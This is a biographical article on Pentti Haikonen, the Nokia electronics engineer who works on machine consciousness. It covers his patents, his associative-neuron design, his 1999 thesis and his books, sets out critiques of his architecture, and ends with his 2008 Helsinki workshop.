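# Pentti O. Haikonen: from electronics engineering at Nokia to machine-consciousness research

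## His education, his posts and the field he entered

Pentti O. A. Haikonen is a Finnish electronics engineer who worked at Nokia Research Center. Since the 1990s he has been trying to design a machine that could be conscious. He works in machine consciousness, a field whose researchers try to build, or to model in machines, features that people associate with consciousness, such as awareness, emotion and imagination. Others in the field read him mainly because he works at the level of circuits. He has proposed an artificial neuron and an architecture made from it, and he has built a small robot, XCR-1, that runs on such neurons without a processor or a program. In its introduction to *Haikonen's Doctoral Thesis*, the website Conscious-Robots.com describes the 1999 work as one of the first doctoral dissertations in the field.

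Haikonen's work also attracted interest partly because of his employer. The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who attended a workshop Haikonen organised in 2008, was pleased to find someone at a major industrial laboratory stating outright that his design, if implemented, would result in a conscious and intelligent robot. Goertzel (2008) was more cautious in *Machine Consciousness (report from the Nokia Workshop)*. He thought the architecture lacked many ingredients of human-level intelligence, but could "quite possibly" produce a conscious intelligence at the level of an animal.

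### Degrees and posts

According to his biography at World Scientific, the publisher of his later work, Haikonen took all three of his degrees at Helsinki University of Technology: a master's in electronics engineering in 1972, a Licentiate in Technology in 1982 and a Doctorate of Technology in 1999, 27 years after his master's. The licentiate is an optional Finnish research degree between the master's and the doctorate.

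The same university was also known for its neural-network research. In January 1982, the year of Haikonen's licentiate, its professor Teuvo Kohonen published the self-organising map, an algorithm that arranges data so that similar items are near one another. Aalto University's *A trailblazer in AI research sought inspiration from the human brain* describes this work. Nothing in Haikonen's biographies indicates that he was Kohonen's pupil, and his thesis appeared in the report series of the Applied Electronics Laboratory, which was not Kohonen's.

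At Nokia his title was Principal Scientist in cognitive technology. His biographies don't give the dates he joined and left the company, but other records indicate that he was there for at least eight years. He signed *A modular neural system for machine cognition* (2000) from Nokia Research Center in Espoo, next to Helsinki. The committee list in *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), from the British AI research society AISB, places him in the Center's "Cognitive Technology Group" in April 2005. His workshop, the *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008* (2008), took place in the Center's Helsinki building in August 2008.

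The World Scientific biography doesn't establish when Haikonen left Nokia. It describes him as "currently" working there and also lists a university post that began in 2009, but the sentence containing "currently" had already appeared in the biography for his 2007 book. The later publisher seems to have copied it, so "currently" may have been out of date by then.

How much Nokia invested in the work is also unclear. Goertzel, who visited for two days and had no budget figures, had the impression that the company had not put "a tremendous amount of resources" behind it but did take it seriously. Haikonen's position was unusual among his peers. The chairs of the 2005 symposium thanked thirteen programme committee members, and he was the only one who gave a company as his affiliation.

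He lectured on machine cognition at his old university, though his biographies don't give the years or name the courses. They also credit him with several patents on cognitive and neural systems. He sat on the board of the Finnish Artificial Intelligence Society, the advisory board of the journal *Cognitive Computation* and the editorial board of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*.

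In 2009, Haikonen became an adjunct professor at the University of Illinois at Springfield. An adjunct normally teaches or does research for a university without being on its permanent faculty. *Pentti O A Haikonen*, a profile on Conscious-Robots.com, lists him as "Full Adjunct Professor" at the address of the philosophy department, which is surprising because his degrees are all in engineering.

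Peter Boltuc, a philosopher at Springfield, is an obvious candidate for the link. He specialises in machine consciousness, and from 2009 to 2014 he co-edited the journal on whose editorial board Haikonen sat, according to University of Illinois Springfield's *Peter Boltuc*. The two men therefore had a journal in common from the year of Haikonen's appointment. However, neither Boltuc's university profile nor Haikonen's biographies credit Boltuc with arranging the post, and they do not explain what it involved. Haikonen went on publishing long afterwards, and his later articles include *Qualia, Consciousness and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

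### What machine consciousness is

In 2007, Haikonen borrowed a definition of his field from Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance, three researchers at the University of Sussex. In *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, their opening paper for the 2005 symposium, they give the field two goals. One is to create artefacts with mental characteristics typical of consciousness. The other is to model those characteristics, as they occur in nature, in embodied systems such as robots.

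Haikonen pursues strong machine consciousness, whose goal is a machine that has experiences. Researchers in weak machine consciousness model conscious states without claiming that the model has any.

Chrisley and colleagues point out that the strong project has opponents on two sides. Dualists hold that no physical account of consciousness can be complete, and some physicalists define consciousness in such biological terms that nothing made of metal and silicon could qualify. Chrisley and colleagues report that many in the field respond with a pragmatic approach, which they call "engineering". These builders will count themselves successful if their system does the kinds of things that require consciousness when a human does them. Chrisley and colleagues list features that such a system might combine, including autonomy, emotion, attention, vivid perception, and the ability to imagine, plan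 and represent its own states.

This gives an engineer a goal, but it does not refute either opponent, because both can grant the behaviour and deny the experience. Chrisley and colleagues concede that people might still doubt whether the machine is "really" conscious. They hope that living with such machines would change the concept of consciousness until people could no longer conceive of a system with the right architecture lacking awareness. A dualist could accept this prediction about what people will come to think and still say that those people would be wrong.

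### Qualia

The remaining doubt is about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. A camera can register light of a certain wavelength, and a computer can label it "red", without red looking like anything to either of them. According to World Scientific's summary of Haikonen's book, thoughts and sensations rest on patterns of neural firing, yet nobody perceives the firing itself. For Haikonen, the basic problem of consciousness is how that firing comes to appear as a colour, a sound or a thought.

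He has stated his standard for a conscious machine in more than one way. In his paper for the 2005 symposium, he proposed that people should deem a machine conscious if it met two conditions. First, an observer would have to be able, in principle, to monitor the machine and verify that it had inner speech (words it produces and perceives internally without speaking them) and inner imagery. Second, the machine would have to be able to report this content and recognise it as the product of its own imagination.

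A few years later, Haikonen set a more demanding standard than that of the engineering approach. In *Haikonen's comment on article by Doan*, a reply to Trung Doan's analysis of his architecture, he allowed that his machine may be conscious, since it perceives its surroundings and its own body and can introspect. But all of this could happen subconsciously, as most human mental processing does. He wrote that conscious processing is distinguished by reportability, the ability of one part of a system to pass its content to other parts or to an outside observer. His design has this ability, but the "final criteria" is whether the machine perceives the world through qualia, which need not resemble human ones. This standard is much harder to apply, because an observer can check a report but has no agreed way to check for qualia from outside.

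In the autumn of 2009, Haikonen debated machine qualia with the philosopher William Lycan on a web forum of the National Humanities Center, an American research institute. Lycan argued that any good objection to qualia in machines would apply equally to qualia in humans. His example was an imaginary android, Harry, whose behaviour and internal processing match a human being's. Haikonen answered that Harry has no experiences because, like the cartoon character Homer Simpson, he does not exist.

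Lycan (2009), in *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, replied that Haikonen had mistaken the purpose of the Harry example. Lycan was arguing against the claim that a non-biological being with qualia is conceptually impossible, and one coherent imaginary case is enough to refute that claim. Lycan is right about the logic. He also granted that there may be contingent reasons why nobody could build a sentient being from electronic parts, and that these would have to be discovered empirically. Haikonen's circuits address this empirical question, which the Harry example does not help to answer.

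### The field in the 1990s

In the preface to his 2007 book *Robot Brains*, Haikonen dates the first serious papers on machine consciousness to the early 1990s. The first researchers he names are John Taylor, a mathematician at King's College London, and Igor Aleksander, who both proposed neural mechanisms for consciousness and mind. Aleksander was the closest to Haikonen in background. He held a chair in neural systems engineering at Imperial College London, and his work had started with individual neurons in the mid-1960s, as Moore notes in the introduction to an interview with him, *Igor Aleksander*.

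Haikonen next names Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who combined neural networks with explicit symbols and later reviewed *Robot Brains*. He also names the psychologist Arnold Trehub and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, but notes that their algorithms for cognitive processing did not directly address machine consciousness. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at Birmingham, had outlined in more general terms what a mind requires. Haikonen cites Daniel Dennett and Bernard Baars for the philosophical side, although Baars is a psychologist.

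This is one participant's list, and it favours people who proposed mechanisms. Chrisley and colleagues were less sure that there was a founding generation, and wrote in 2005 that there was "no clear consensus" on what the first approaches had been. The field had few meetings of its own while Haikonen was working on his doctorate. The symposia that Chrisley and colleagues cite as evidence of its emergence run from 2001, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York and Skövde in Sweden, to 2004 in Antwerp.

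Haikonen mentions himself last in the preface, in a single sentence saying that he began his work on machine cognition "in the same decade". He does not claim priority over Taylor or Aleksander. The available dates are consistent with his account. His 2007 biography credits him with more than ten years of research on the subject, and he presented *An Associative Neural Model for a Cognitive System* (1998) the year before his doctorate.

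His papers of 1998 and 2000 have "cognition" in their titles, not "consciousness". In his thesis abstract, he sets out to build a system that duplicates human processes such as inner imagery, inner speech and sensations, "perhaps even consciousness". He seems to have come to the subject of consciousness through cognition, as something that might follow from copying enough of human thinking. His biographies mention no teacher or event that led him to the subject.

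Haikonen holds that the brain is not a computer and that thinking is not the execution of a string of commands. In the introduction to *Robot Brains*, he argues that a chess program can beat a grandmaster, but the intelligence in it belongs to the programmer who wrote the rules, and the machine understands nothing because it doesn't use meanings. He compared the self-awareness of the robots of the time to that of "a cuckoo clock on a good day".

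By 2005, Chrisley and colleagues had grouped Haikonen with researchers who treat imagination as essential to consciousness. In the simplest version of this approach, a robot predicts what its senses would register if it made a certain movement. It then treats that prediction as real input and predicts the result of a second movement, and so on, until it has run through a whole course of action without moving. These predictions have the same format as perceptions but are not perceptions of anything present, which makes it more plausible to say that the robot has an inner life. Chrisley and colleagues found it striking that Haikonen tried to join imagination to attention and decision-making in his model.

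### The conventional artificial neuron

Haikonen shared with Taylor and Aleksander the conviction that the place to start was the neuron. The standard artificial neuron goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who published it in 1943, and Haikonen describes it in *Associative neural networks*, a chapter of *Robot Brains*. The unit receives a number of input signals x(1), x(2) and so on. It multiplies each by a weight, w(1), w(2) and so on, which sets how much that input counts, and adds up the products:

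s = w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + … + w(n)x(n)

The neuron produces an output signal y only when the sum s exceeds a threshold. Most later networks learn by adjusting the weights.

An example neuron has three inputs, with weights of 0.5 for "red", 0.9 for "loud" and 0.4 for "round", and a threshold of 0.8. A silent red apple switches on the first and third inputs, which sum to 0.9, so the neuron fires. A loud noise in the dark switches on only the second input, which also gives 0.9, so the neuron fires in exactly the same way. Later stages that receive only this output cannot distinguish the apple from the noise.

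Designers of conventional networks use many neurons with different weights, so that the pattern across all of them preserves what a single output loses. Haikonen wanted each signal to keep its meaning by itself. He describes the neuron in his thesis as "non-numeric", and it preserves what he calls the point-of-origin meaning of its signals.

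## From video circuits to an artificial neuron: the patents and the 1999 doctorate

Haikonen's earliest patent is about videoconferencing. Patent Leaderboard's *Pentti Haikonen*, an online list of his US patents, has six entries, and the first two concern video transmission. Grant dates don't reliably show the order in which he worked, because a patent office can take years to reach a decision. One of his video patents was granted in 2001, two years after his doctorate, although the first application for it dates from 1994. The table therefore also gives the earliest known filing date for each invention. The sixth entry is a reissue of the last patent in the table.

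| Invention | US patent | Earliest known filing | US grant | Assignee at grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting changed areas in live video | 4,855,825 | 5 December 1985 | 8 August 1989 | VTT |
| Video compression using contours | 6,304,605 | 13 September 1994 | 16 October 2001 | Nokia Mobile Phones |
| Associative neuron | 6,625,588 | 26 March 1997 | 23 September 2003 | Nokia |
| Synapse for the associative neuron | 7,092,921 | 22 December 2000 | 15 August 2006 | Nokia |
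| Circuit elements with logically entangled terminals | 7,161,385 | 18 March 2004 | 9 January 2007 | Nokia |

An assignee is the organisation that holds the rights to a patent, and VTT is the Technical Research Centre of Finland. Haikonen may have worked there in 1985, but inventors can sign their rights over to an organisation that doesn't employ them, so the patents can't establish where he worked during the gaps in his employment record.

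### Compressing video

In 1985, videoconferences had to use lines far too slow for full moving pictures, such as a 64 kbit/s data line. Engineers were already storing the last picture sent, comparing each new frame with it and transmitting only the areas that had changed. The hard part was setting the threshold for how big a change had to be before the system sent it. If the threshold was too high, part of the line's capacity went unused, and if it was too low, there was too much to send and the picture became less lively.

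In *Method and apparatus for detecting the most powerfully changed picture areas*, Santamaki, Korhonen and Haikonen (1989) set a new threshold for each frame. Their circuit ranks the areas by how much they changed and picks as many as the line can carry, starting with the most changed. It also raises each pixel's change to an even power, such as 2, before adding up the changes in an area. With squaring, one pixel that changes by 4 contributes 16, while four pixels that each change by 1 contribute only 4 in total. The circuit therefore favours sharp local changes such as moving contours, which the inventors considered important for picture quality.

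Haikonen made his next video invention alone, and Nokia first applied for a patent on it in October 1991. *Method for video compression* (Haikonen, 1993) varied the number of bits according to the content of the picture. A block of 64 pixels took 214 bits if all the pixels differed and 5 bits if the block was uniformly grey.

In the contour patent, *Video compressing method wherein the direction and location of contours*, Haikonen, Juhola and Latva-Rasku (2001) assumed a much lower data rate of 8 kbit/s, which left about 15 bits for each block of 64 pixels. They drew up a catalogue of 192 simple patterns, most with a single edge. The encoder finds the pattern closest to the block and sends its short code, along with some information about brightness or colour. According to the European Patent Office's record, *Video compression method* (2001), the first Finnish application is dated 13 September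 1994.

*Method and device for the search for a prediction block* (Haikonen, 2000), another application from 1994, describes a faster way to find a stored picture block that resembles a new one. The device derives an identifier from the content of each stored block and uses it as the memory address for the block's location. It then derives an identifier from the new block in the same way and looks at that address, which takes far less calculation than comparing the new block with every candidate.

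Like the 1985 system, the associative neuron compares its input with what it has stored and reacts to the difference, and like the 1994 device, it retrieves something by its content. These similarities may not mean that the neuron grew out of the video circuits, because comparing a frame with a stored one was ordinary practice in video coding, and Haikonen draws no connection to his video work in the neuron patent. He doesn't say in any of these documents why he turned to cognition.

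For a time, Haikonen worked on both video circuits and artificial neurons. Haikonen (1994) proposed an associative neuron in *Towards associative non-algorithmic neural networks*, a paper for a conference in Orlando that ended on 2 July 1994, about ten weeks before the first filing of the contour patent. The paper gives his address as the Laboratory of Computer and Information Science at Helsinki University of Technology, which was also Kohonen's laboratory, so the two men probably had some contact.

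### How the associative neuron works

The signals in Haikonen's 1994 neuron already had inherent meaning, the property he cared about most. He listed Pavlovian conditioning, feature detection, and short-term and long-term memory among the neuron's uses. On 26 March 1997 he applied for a Finnish patent on an associative neuron, and an international application followed almost exactly a year later (European Patent Office, *Associative neuron in an artificial neural network*, 2000).

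In the US version of the patent, *Associative neuron in an artificial neural network*, Haikonen complains that the meaning of signals becomes "blurred" in wide networks of conventional neurons, which makes the networks hard to design and manage. To produce attention, for example, a designer has to strengthen activity in one part of the network and weaken it in another, but has no clear way to tell where, when or by how much. Haikonen also wanted to make training easier. He writes that his neurons learn quickly and that "even one example may suffice", but he gives no measurements or comparison with other training methods.

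The neuron has one main input, S, and any number of auxiliary inputs, A1 to An. Each auxiliary input has a weight, but the main signal is unweighted and goes straight to a part of the circuit that Haikonen calls the nucleus.

Learning follows a version of Hebb's rule: the weight of an auxiliary signal increases whenever that signal and S are active at the same time. In the patent's example circuit, the weight is a voltage on a capacitor, which charges through a resistor for as long as both signals are on. The resistor and capacitor determine how fast the weight grows, so one example is enough only if the signals overlap for long enough.

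To recall what it has learned, the neuron treats its auxiliary signals as a conventional neuron treats its inputs. It forms their weighted sum, U, and compares U with a threshold. The result, V, is 1 if U exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A conventional neuron would stop here and send V out as its output. Haikonen's nucleus combines V with the main signal to produce four outputs:

- S OR V is the main output. It is active if the main signal is present or if the auxiliary signals evoke it.
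- S AND V, which he labels "Yes", indicates a match between the main signal and the auxiliary signals.
- NOT S AND V, labelled "No", indicates that the main signal is absent although the auxiliary signals predict it.
- S AND NOT V, labelled "No association", indicates that the main signal has arrived without the auxiliary signals predicting it. Haikonen calls this output a "surprise indicator".

This example uses numbers that are not Haikonen's. Suppose S is a signal from a dog's food sensor, A1 is the sound of a bell, A2 is the light of a lamp and A3 is the sound of rain. The bell and the lamp have regularly accompanied food, so A1 and A2 each have a weight of 1. Rain has never accompanied food, so A3 has a weight of 0. The threshold is 1.5.

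| Active inputs | U | V | S OR V (main output) | S AND V (match) | NOT S AND V (expected but absent) | S AND NOT V (surprise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, A1 and A2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 and A2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the bell and the lamp occur without food, the main output is still active and sends the signal for food to the rest of the network, so a single neuron shows Pavlovian conditioning. The "No" output is also active because the food is absent. Food alone activates the surprise indicator. The bell alone has no effect because its weight of 1 is below the threshold.

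The main output wire stands for food whenever it is active, whether a sensor or a memory activated it. This avoids the confusion between the apple and the noise in the conventional neuron, but only for the main signal. If a smell and a voice also came to evoke food, they would produce the same main output as the bell and the lamp, and a later stage that received only this output couldn't tell the two pairs apart. To preserve the meaning of every signal, a designer needs a separate neuron for each one, with that signal as its main input. The designer also has to supply the sensor that detects food, because the wire gets its meaning from what it is connected to.

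Fast learning can also make the neuron permanently learn a chance coincidence of two signals, because a diode stops the capacitor from discharging and a weight that has gone up stays up. To guard against this, Haikonen includes a control input, C, which allows learning only when it is active. He compares it to the way people sense whether a new situation is worth learning. The comparison does not explain how another part of the network would decide when to activate C. A further input, "Inhibit", turns off all the outputs. A delay circuit ends each main output pulse after a fixed time and makes the neuron wait before it can fire again.

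Few of these parts were new. Haikonen later acknowledged that the associative memory is "a rather old invention", and Hebb's rule was already familiar. The patent covers the addition of the nucleus, in any version with the main output and at least one of the other three outputs.

### The 1999 thesis

In the title of his thesis, Haikonen describes an artificial cognitive system with a new kind of neuron and a modular architecture, "with Implications to Machine Consciousness". In the abstract reproduced in *Haikonen's Doctoral Thesis*, he contrasts artificial cognition with rule-based artificial intelligence, in which programmers write the rules a machine follows. He wanted to copy human thinking but didn't regard his machine as necessarily a model of the brain, and he thought engineers could adapt it to practical uses.

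*Pentti Haikonen's architecture for conscious machines*, a later account by Doan that draws on the thesis and Haikonen's books, gives an example of the contrast. A quality-control computer in a ball factory measures a ball's diameter and runs if-then statements to decide whether to reject it. In Haikonen's machine, the sight of a ball evokes whatever the machine has associated with balls, such as the word "ball" or the memory of one rolling away.

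A single neuron can't hold an association of that kind, so Haikonen uses groups of them. In Doan's illustration, a circuit behind the camera turns the picture of a yellow ball into 10,000 signals, each on its own wire. The wires for "round" and "yellow" are on, and those for "square" and "blue" are off. The spoken word "ball" turns on 270 of another 1,000 wires. These sound signals are the main inputs of 1,000 neurons, and the visual signals are among their auxiliary inputs. If the word and the image repeatedly occur together, the neurons link the two patterns. After that, the image of a ball alone turns on the same 270 outputs.

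The evoked pattern then returns to the perception stage, where signals from the microphone come in, and the machine processes it much as if it had heard the word. Haikonen calls this perception/response feedback loop "reentrant" because the signals enter perception again. The loop gives the machine inner speech in a hearing module and inner imagery in a vision module.

The thesis system consists of several such loops running in parallel, with associative connections that let one module report its activity to the others "in their own terms". For example, when the hearing module registers the word "ball", the visual module can respond with an image of a ball. Haikonen later treated this reportability as the mark of conscious processing.

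Because of the feedback, the machine could mistake what it imagines for what it perceives. Haikonen writes in the abstract that his system distinguishes between externally and internally evoked representations, but he doesn't explain there how. The neuron's additional outputs could provide the distinction. In the dog example, the main output is the same for real and remembered food, but the "Yes" output is active only for real food and the "No" output only for remembered food.

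Haikonen writes that the system has several features "commonly attributed to consciousness". It perceives, and it has inner imagery, inner speech, attention and short-term memory. It can report across modules and tell internally evoked representations from external ones. It is also introspective, by which he means that it perceives its own inner representations when they return to perception.

This claim is much weaker than saying that the system is conscious, which Haikonen doesn't say in the abstract. He defines the features by what the signals do. An engineer can check from a circuit diagram whether evoked signals return to the perception stage. If they do, the machine is introspective in his sense, but the diagram doesn't show whether it feels anything when this happens.

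He tested the neuron and the whole system in computer simulations with visual and linguistic input. The simulations are evidence that the design works as he described it, but they can't have produced a conscious machine by his later standard, which requires qualia. About a decade after the thesis, Haikonen wrote in his reply to Doan that software versions of his architecture "will lack qualia, I am sure". The abstract doesn't indicate whether he already thought so in 1999.

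### After the doctorate

A year later, Haikonen presented the modular system at a neural-network conference in Como, Italy, in the paper that listed Nokia Research Center as his affiliation. He described it as "a step towards thinking machines". Like the thesis, the abstract covers inner imagery, inner speech, perception, attention and learning, but it doesn't mention consciousness.

He also returned to the neuron's learning rule. Nokia's *Artificial associative neuron synapse*, first filed in Finland in December 2000, describes a method that samples the product of two signals at several moments. The circuit then uses the stored samples to determine whether to give the connection a weight. This should make the neuron less likely to learn from a single coincidence, though it presumably also reduces the ability to learn from one example that he had advertised in 1997.

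His last US patent, *Circuit elements and parallel computational networks with logically entangled terminals* (Haikonen, 2007), is less closely related to the artificial neuron. It deals with sets of variables in which the values allowed for one depend on the values of the others, as in a sudoku. By the time the patent was reissued in 2012, the rights belonged to Intellectual Ventures I LLC, an American patent-holding company.

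The neuron itself was later built as a chip. In the 1997 application, Haikonen had suggested building it with EEPROM, a type of memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. *An Associative Neuron Group Microchip with analog EEPROM weight matrix*, a 2006 conference paper from VTT and Nokia Research Center, describes a chip that stores its weights in EEPROM. It contained 8 associative neurons and 128 synapses, and in measurements it associated groups of signals as its designers intended. The neuron group in Doan's illustration, which stores words for a single module, has 15 million synapses and would require more than 100,000 of these chips.

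## Two books and a workshop at Nokia, 2003 to 2008

Haikonen wrote his first book, *The Cognitive Approach to Conscious Machines* (Haikonen, 2003), for readers who might know little about either computing or consciousness. The first part covers computers, artificial intelligence and neural networks, the second covers cognition and consciousness, and the third presents his own design. The publisher, Imprint Academic, marketed the book to students as well as professionals. Four years later Wiley published *Robot Brains*, a shorter book for engineers and postgraduates, in which Haikonen developed the design as circuits.

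### The case against the computer

Haikonen denies that the brain is a computer or a numerical calculator. "We do not think by numbers," he writes, in a passage that Wiley quotes in its description of *Robot Brains*. This is a weak argument by itself, because a brain could calculate without its owner being aware of it, just as people don't notice their neurons firing. The neuron he designed also adds up weighted signals and compares the sum with a threshold, which looks a lot like arithmetic. His position is easier to defend as a design principle, because the signals in his machine stand for features such as "round" or "yellow" instead of numbers, and no program determines what happens to them.

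He therefore proposed to reproduce perception, inner imagery, inner speech and emotion through the machine's wiring. Gupta's review, which shares the book's title, *The Cognitive Approach to Conscious Machines*, quotes Haikonen's list of requirements. The designer needs a way to represent information, as well as processing elements that can handle it. The architecture must have room for sensors, motors, perception and introspection, and must ground the meaning of its signals in the world. It must also support reasoning, emotions and language. Haikonen already had the associative neuron and the perception/response feedback loop from his thesis.

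For Haikonen, the "real challenge" of consciousness is that it seems immaterial. He argues that his machine would be aware of its own existence and mental content, and would perceive that content as immaterial. Near the end of the book, he wonders whether the machine would repeat Descartes' error and conclude that it had an immaterial mind.

He also saw that a complex machine might feel nothing and still "insist that it has subjective experiences", as Gupta quotes him. This is a problem for his test of inner speech and inner imagery, which dates from the same book. An observer monitoring the circuits could expose a machine that merely recites a claim to be conscious, but a machine that had real inner speech and felt nothing would pass the test.

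The book's reviewers liked its clarity. Gupta thought undergraduates could follow it, and Mitch Parsell, in the journal *Psyche*, recommended it for "serious researchers in modelling consciousness". Raúl Arrabales, a machine-consciousness researcher at Carlos III University in Madrid, reviewed the book on Conscious-Robots.com under the title *The Cognitive Approach to Conscious Machines*. He knew of no other framework that covered the problem so broadly, and he praised Haikonen's practical solutions to hard problems such as generating speech. He thought readers who already knew computer science and consciousness studies could skip to the third part. Neither Gupta nor Arrabales raised a technical objection to the design.

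### Signals that stand for other things

In Haikonen's neuron, each main signal keeps one meaning, such as "round". Language needs more than this, because the sound of the word "ball" doesn't resemble the object it names. In his comment on Doan's analysis, Haikonen explains that a group of signals representing one thing can also act as a symbol for something completely different. The signals for the sound of "ball" still represent a sound, but through association they also stand for the object. Without this ability, he writes, the machine could not have natural language or inner speech.

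In *You Only Live Twice*, his paper for the 2005 AISB symposium, Haikonen had compared this to children's play. A child who pretends a stone is a car knows it isn't one, but during the game the stone carries the associations of a car.

Haikonen also explains in the paper why he uses groups of signals. A designer could give every object its own wire, which Haikonen calls a "grandmother" signal. This is the most compact way to represent any one object, but the wiring becomes unmanageable as the number of objects grows. He therefore reserves single wires for elementary features, which he calls "alphabets", and represents an object by a combination of them. Ten wires can represent only ten objects if each object has its own wire, but they have 1,024 combinations of on and off. Combinations also make imagination easier because the machine can change one feature at a time, which it can't do when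 a single wire represents the whole object. To imagine a blue ball, it can take the pattern for a yellow one, turn "yellow" off and turn "blue" on.

Haikonen points out that people can open their hand by the right amount to grasp a familiar object with their eyes closed, without any clear image of it. In his circuit, a few "token" signals can similarly stand for the whole array of visual features and evoke the finger positions directly.

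He extended the idea to whole sentences. In *Towards "Natural" Natural Language in Machine Cognition*, Haikonen (2008) rejects preprogrammed grammar and vocabulary. He proposes that a listener combines sensory information into a "situation model", a constantly updated inner representation of what is going on, and that words describe or evoke such models. The machine would understand language with the same processes it uses to understand the world. Doan credits the design with elementary sentences such as "ball round" and "ball not purple", which are far simpler than conversation.

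A machine that can let one thing stand for another also needs to keep track of what is real. The neuron's extra outputs help separate a present object from an evoked one, but they don't show whether a memory is of something that happened or something the machine imagined. In the AISB paper, Haikonen writes that it "would help" if memories carried some value for true, false or make-believe, but he doesn't give a circuit for this there.

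### Interference

An associative memory links two patterns so that one evokes the other. Its weakness is interference, in which stored patterns that share signals get mixed up. Haikonen blames interference for the limited popularity of associative memories and describes his own contribution as a way to avoid it.

Suppose a machine has three feature wires, for "round", "yellow" and "fuzzy". A plain yellow ball produces the signals 1, 1, 0, and a tennis ball produces 1, 1, 1. In a simple associator, the word "ball" has a weight of 1 from "round" and "yellow", and "tennis ball" has a weight of 1 from all three wires. When the plain ball appears, both words receive a sum of 2, so the sums don't distinguish them.

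The third chapter of *Robot Brains* covers a series of associators, including some based on Hamming distance, the number of positions where two patterns differ. The plain ball's pattern matches the stored pattern for "ball" exactly and differs from the one for "tennis ball" in one position. A circuit that picks the smallest distance therefore picks "ball", because it takes the lack of fuzziness into account, unlike the simple associator.

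Three wires have eight possible patterns, and a memory of this kind could distinguish all eight if it had a neuron for each. In his comment on Doan, Haikonen makes the general claim that his methods allow an associative memory to use its full capacity without interference, and that this capacity can equal that of a random access memory, the ordinary kind in computers, of similar complexity. A memory that is only partly full also classifies its input. In the invented example, something round that is neither yellow nor fuzzy is 1, 0, 0, which differs from "ball" in one position and from "tennis ball" in two, so it evokes "ball".

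Doan was more cautious about capacity. He wrote that a group of 1,000 neurons could in theory produce 2 to the power of 1,000 different patterns, but that interference would make the practical number far smaller. The two men disagree less than it seems. If each of the 15 million synapses in Doan's neuron group counts as one bit, an ordinary memory of the same size would hold 15,000 arbitrary patterns of 1,000 bits. Even without interference, the group would fall far short of the theoretical figure, but with one word per pattern, 15,000 patterns would still make a decent vocabulary.

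### What happens when the machine sees a ball

Doan's 2009 analysis is the easiest way to see how the parts work together. Suppose the machine has learned the word "ball", and a yellow ball once hit it and damaged its skin. Its camera now turns to another yellow ball.

The machine broadcasts the pattern for the ball to its neuron groups, which respond with the word for it and may also evoke a blue ball from last week or a ball rolling down a slope. These patterns evoke others in turn. The machine can also imagine a ball rolling uphill, which it has never seen, by reversing a remembered sequence.

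While the ball lies still, the camera's input matches that of a moment before. If the ball moves, the neuron groups produce a mismatch signal, which attracts attention.

The sight of the ball has also evoked the memory of the accident, which the machine stored together with the pain and its own retreat. This gives the memory what Doan calls high emotional significance, which keeps the signals for the accident strong while idle thoughts about purple balls fade. The machine readies its motors to back away. Sensors then detect a higher motor current and a tense brake, so the machine perceives its own preparation as well as the ball.

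Haikonen's AISB paper describes a similar competition between thoughts. Present perceptions, earlier thoughts and bodily needs evoke several candidates at once, and the most intense one wins. The system broadcasts only the winner, so only the winner is reportable, and Haikonen identifies it with the conscious thought. He uses this to explain why people talk to themselves in their heads, when the speaker is also the listener and should already know what is coming. He argues that a subconscious process produces the words and the person becomes aware of them only by perceiving them as a kind of heard speech, so no inner speaker knows them in advance.

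Haikonen also proposes a short-term memory that lets the machine return to its starting point when a line of thought leads nowhere, and some mechanism to suppress the candidate thoughts it has already tried. He does not specify that mechanism in the paper.

Doan's main criticism concerned the self. The machine could watch one person after another point to themselves and say "I", and it could perhaps recognise itself in a mirror. But Doan could not see how it would conclude from this that it is itself an "I" and that the perceptions inside it are its own. He thought Haikonen came "tantalizingly close" but had not provided the final step.

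In his comment, Haikonen points to the machine's perception and introspection, but Doan had already granted both, so the comment doesn't supply the missing step. In the AISB paper he argues that a machine that imagines its own actions must have some kind of mental self-image. That is a reason to think the machine needs a self-image, but it doesn't explain how the machine would acquire one.

Doan had described the machine's emotions as following rules such as "Avoid Bad things", and wasn't sure whether the machine could evolve these rules or its builder would have to supply them. Haikonen answered directly that there are no rules apart from some hardwired reactions, and that the machine learns for itself what to avoid.

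Doan rated the design, which nobody had built, below human toddlers and possibly level with some animals on ConsScale, a scale of machine consciousness that Arrabales developed.

### The missing demonstration

Włodzisław Duch, whose work on artificial minds Haikonen cites in his preface, reviewed *Robot Brains: Circuits and Systems for Conscious Machines* for an IEEE journal on neural networks (Duch, 2008). He found some interesting points of view in it and thought it might benefit computational neuroscientists, who usually focus on details, because Haikonen tries to fit everything together. But he found no breakthrough technologies and no demonstration in software or hardware.

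Haikonen's best answer to the complaint that he had made no breakthrough is his work on interference, since he concedes that associative memory itself is old. The complaint about demonstrations is harder to answer. He had simulated his system for the thesis and had experimental chips by 2003, but these tested parts of the design or a simulated version of it.

Arrabales made the same complaint more gently in his *Book Review* of *Robot Brains*. He was surprised to find real circuits in a book with such a title, and thought that anyone with a basic knowledge of electronics could understand them. The only thing he found lacking was a physical robot, which he guessed "would require a big budget".

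Haikonen was confident anyway. In the book's *Epilogue*, he predicts that machine cognition will succeed where symbolic AI has failed, and adds that if it doesn't, "then we have not understood and done it correctly". He reasons that the brain is a working example of a cognitive machine. The brain does show that some mechanism produces cognition, but not that the mechanism is associative neurons in feedback loops. Haikonen's wording also makes it hard to say what result would count against the approach as a whole.

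### The workshop in Helsinki

On 21 and 22 August 2008, Haikonen brought many researchers in his field to Nokia for a workshop on machine consciousness. It was held on the last two days of the Finnish Artificial Intelligence Conference, and the programme in *13th Finnish Artificial Intelligence Conference (STeP 2008)* included three and a half hours for discussion. Igor Aleksander opened with a talk called "Back to Basics". The proceedings, *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008*, list 17 contributions, and Haikonen's is the only one from Nokia.

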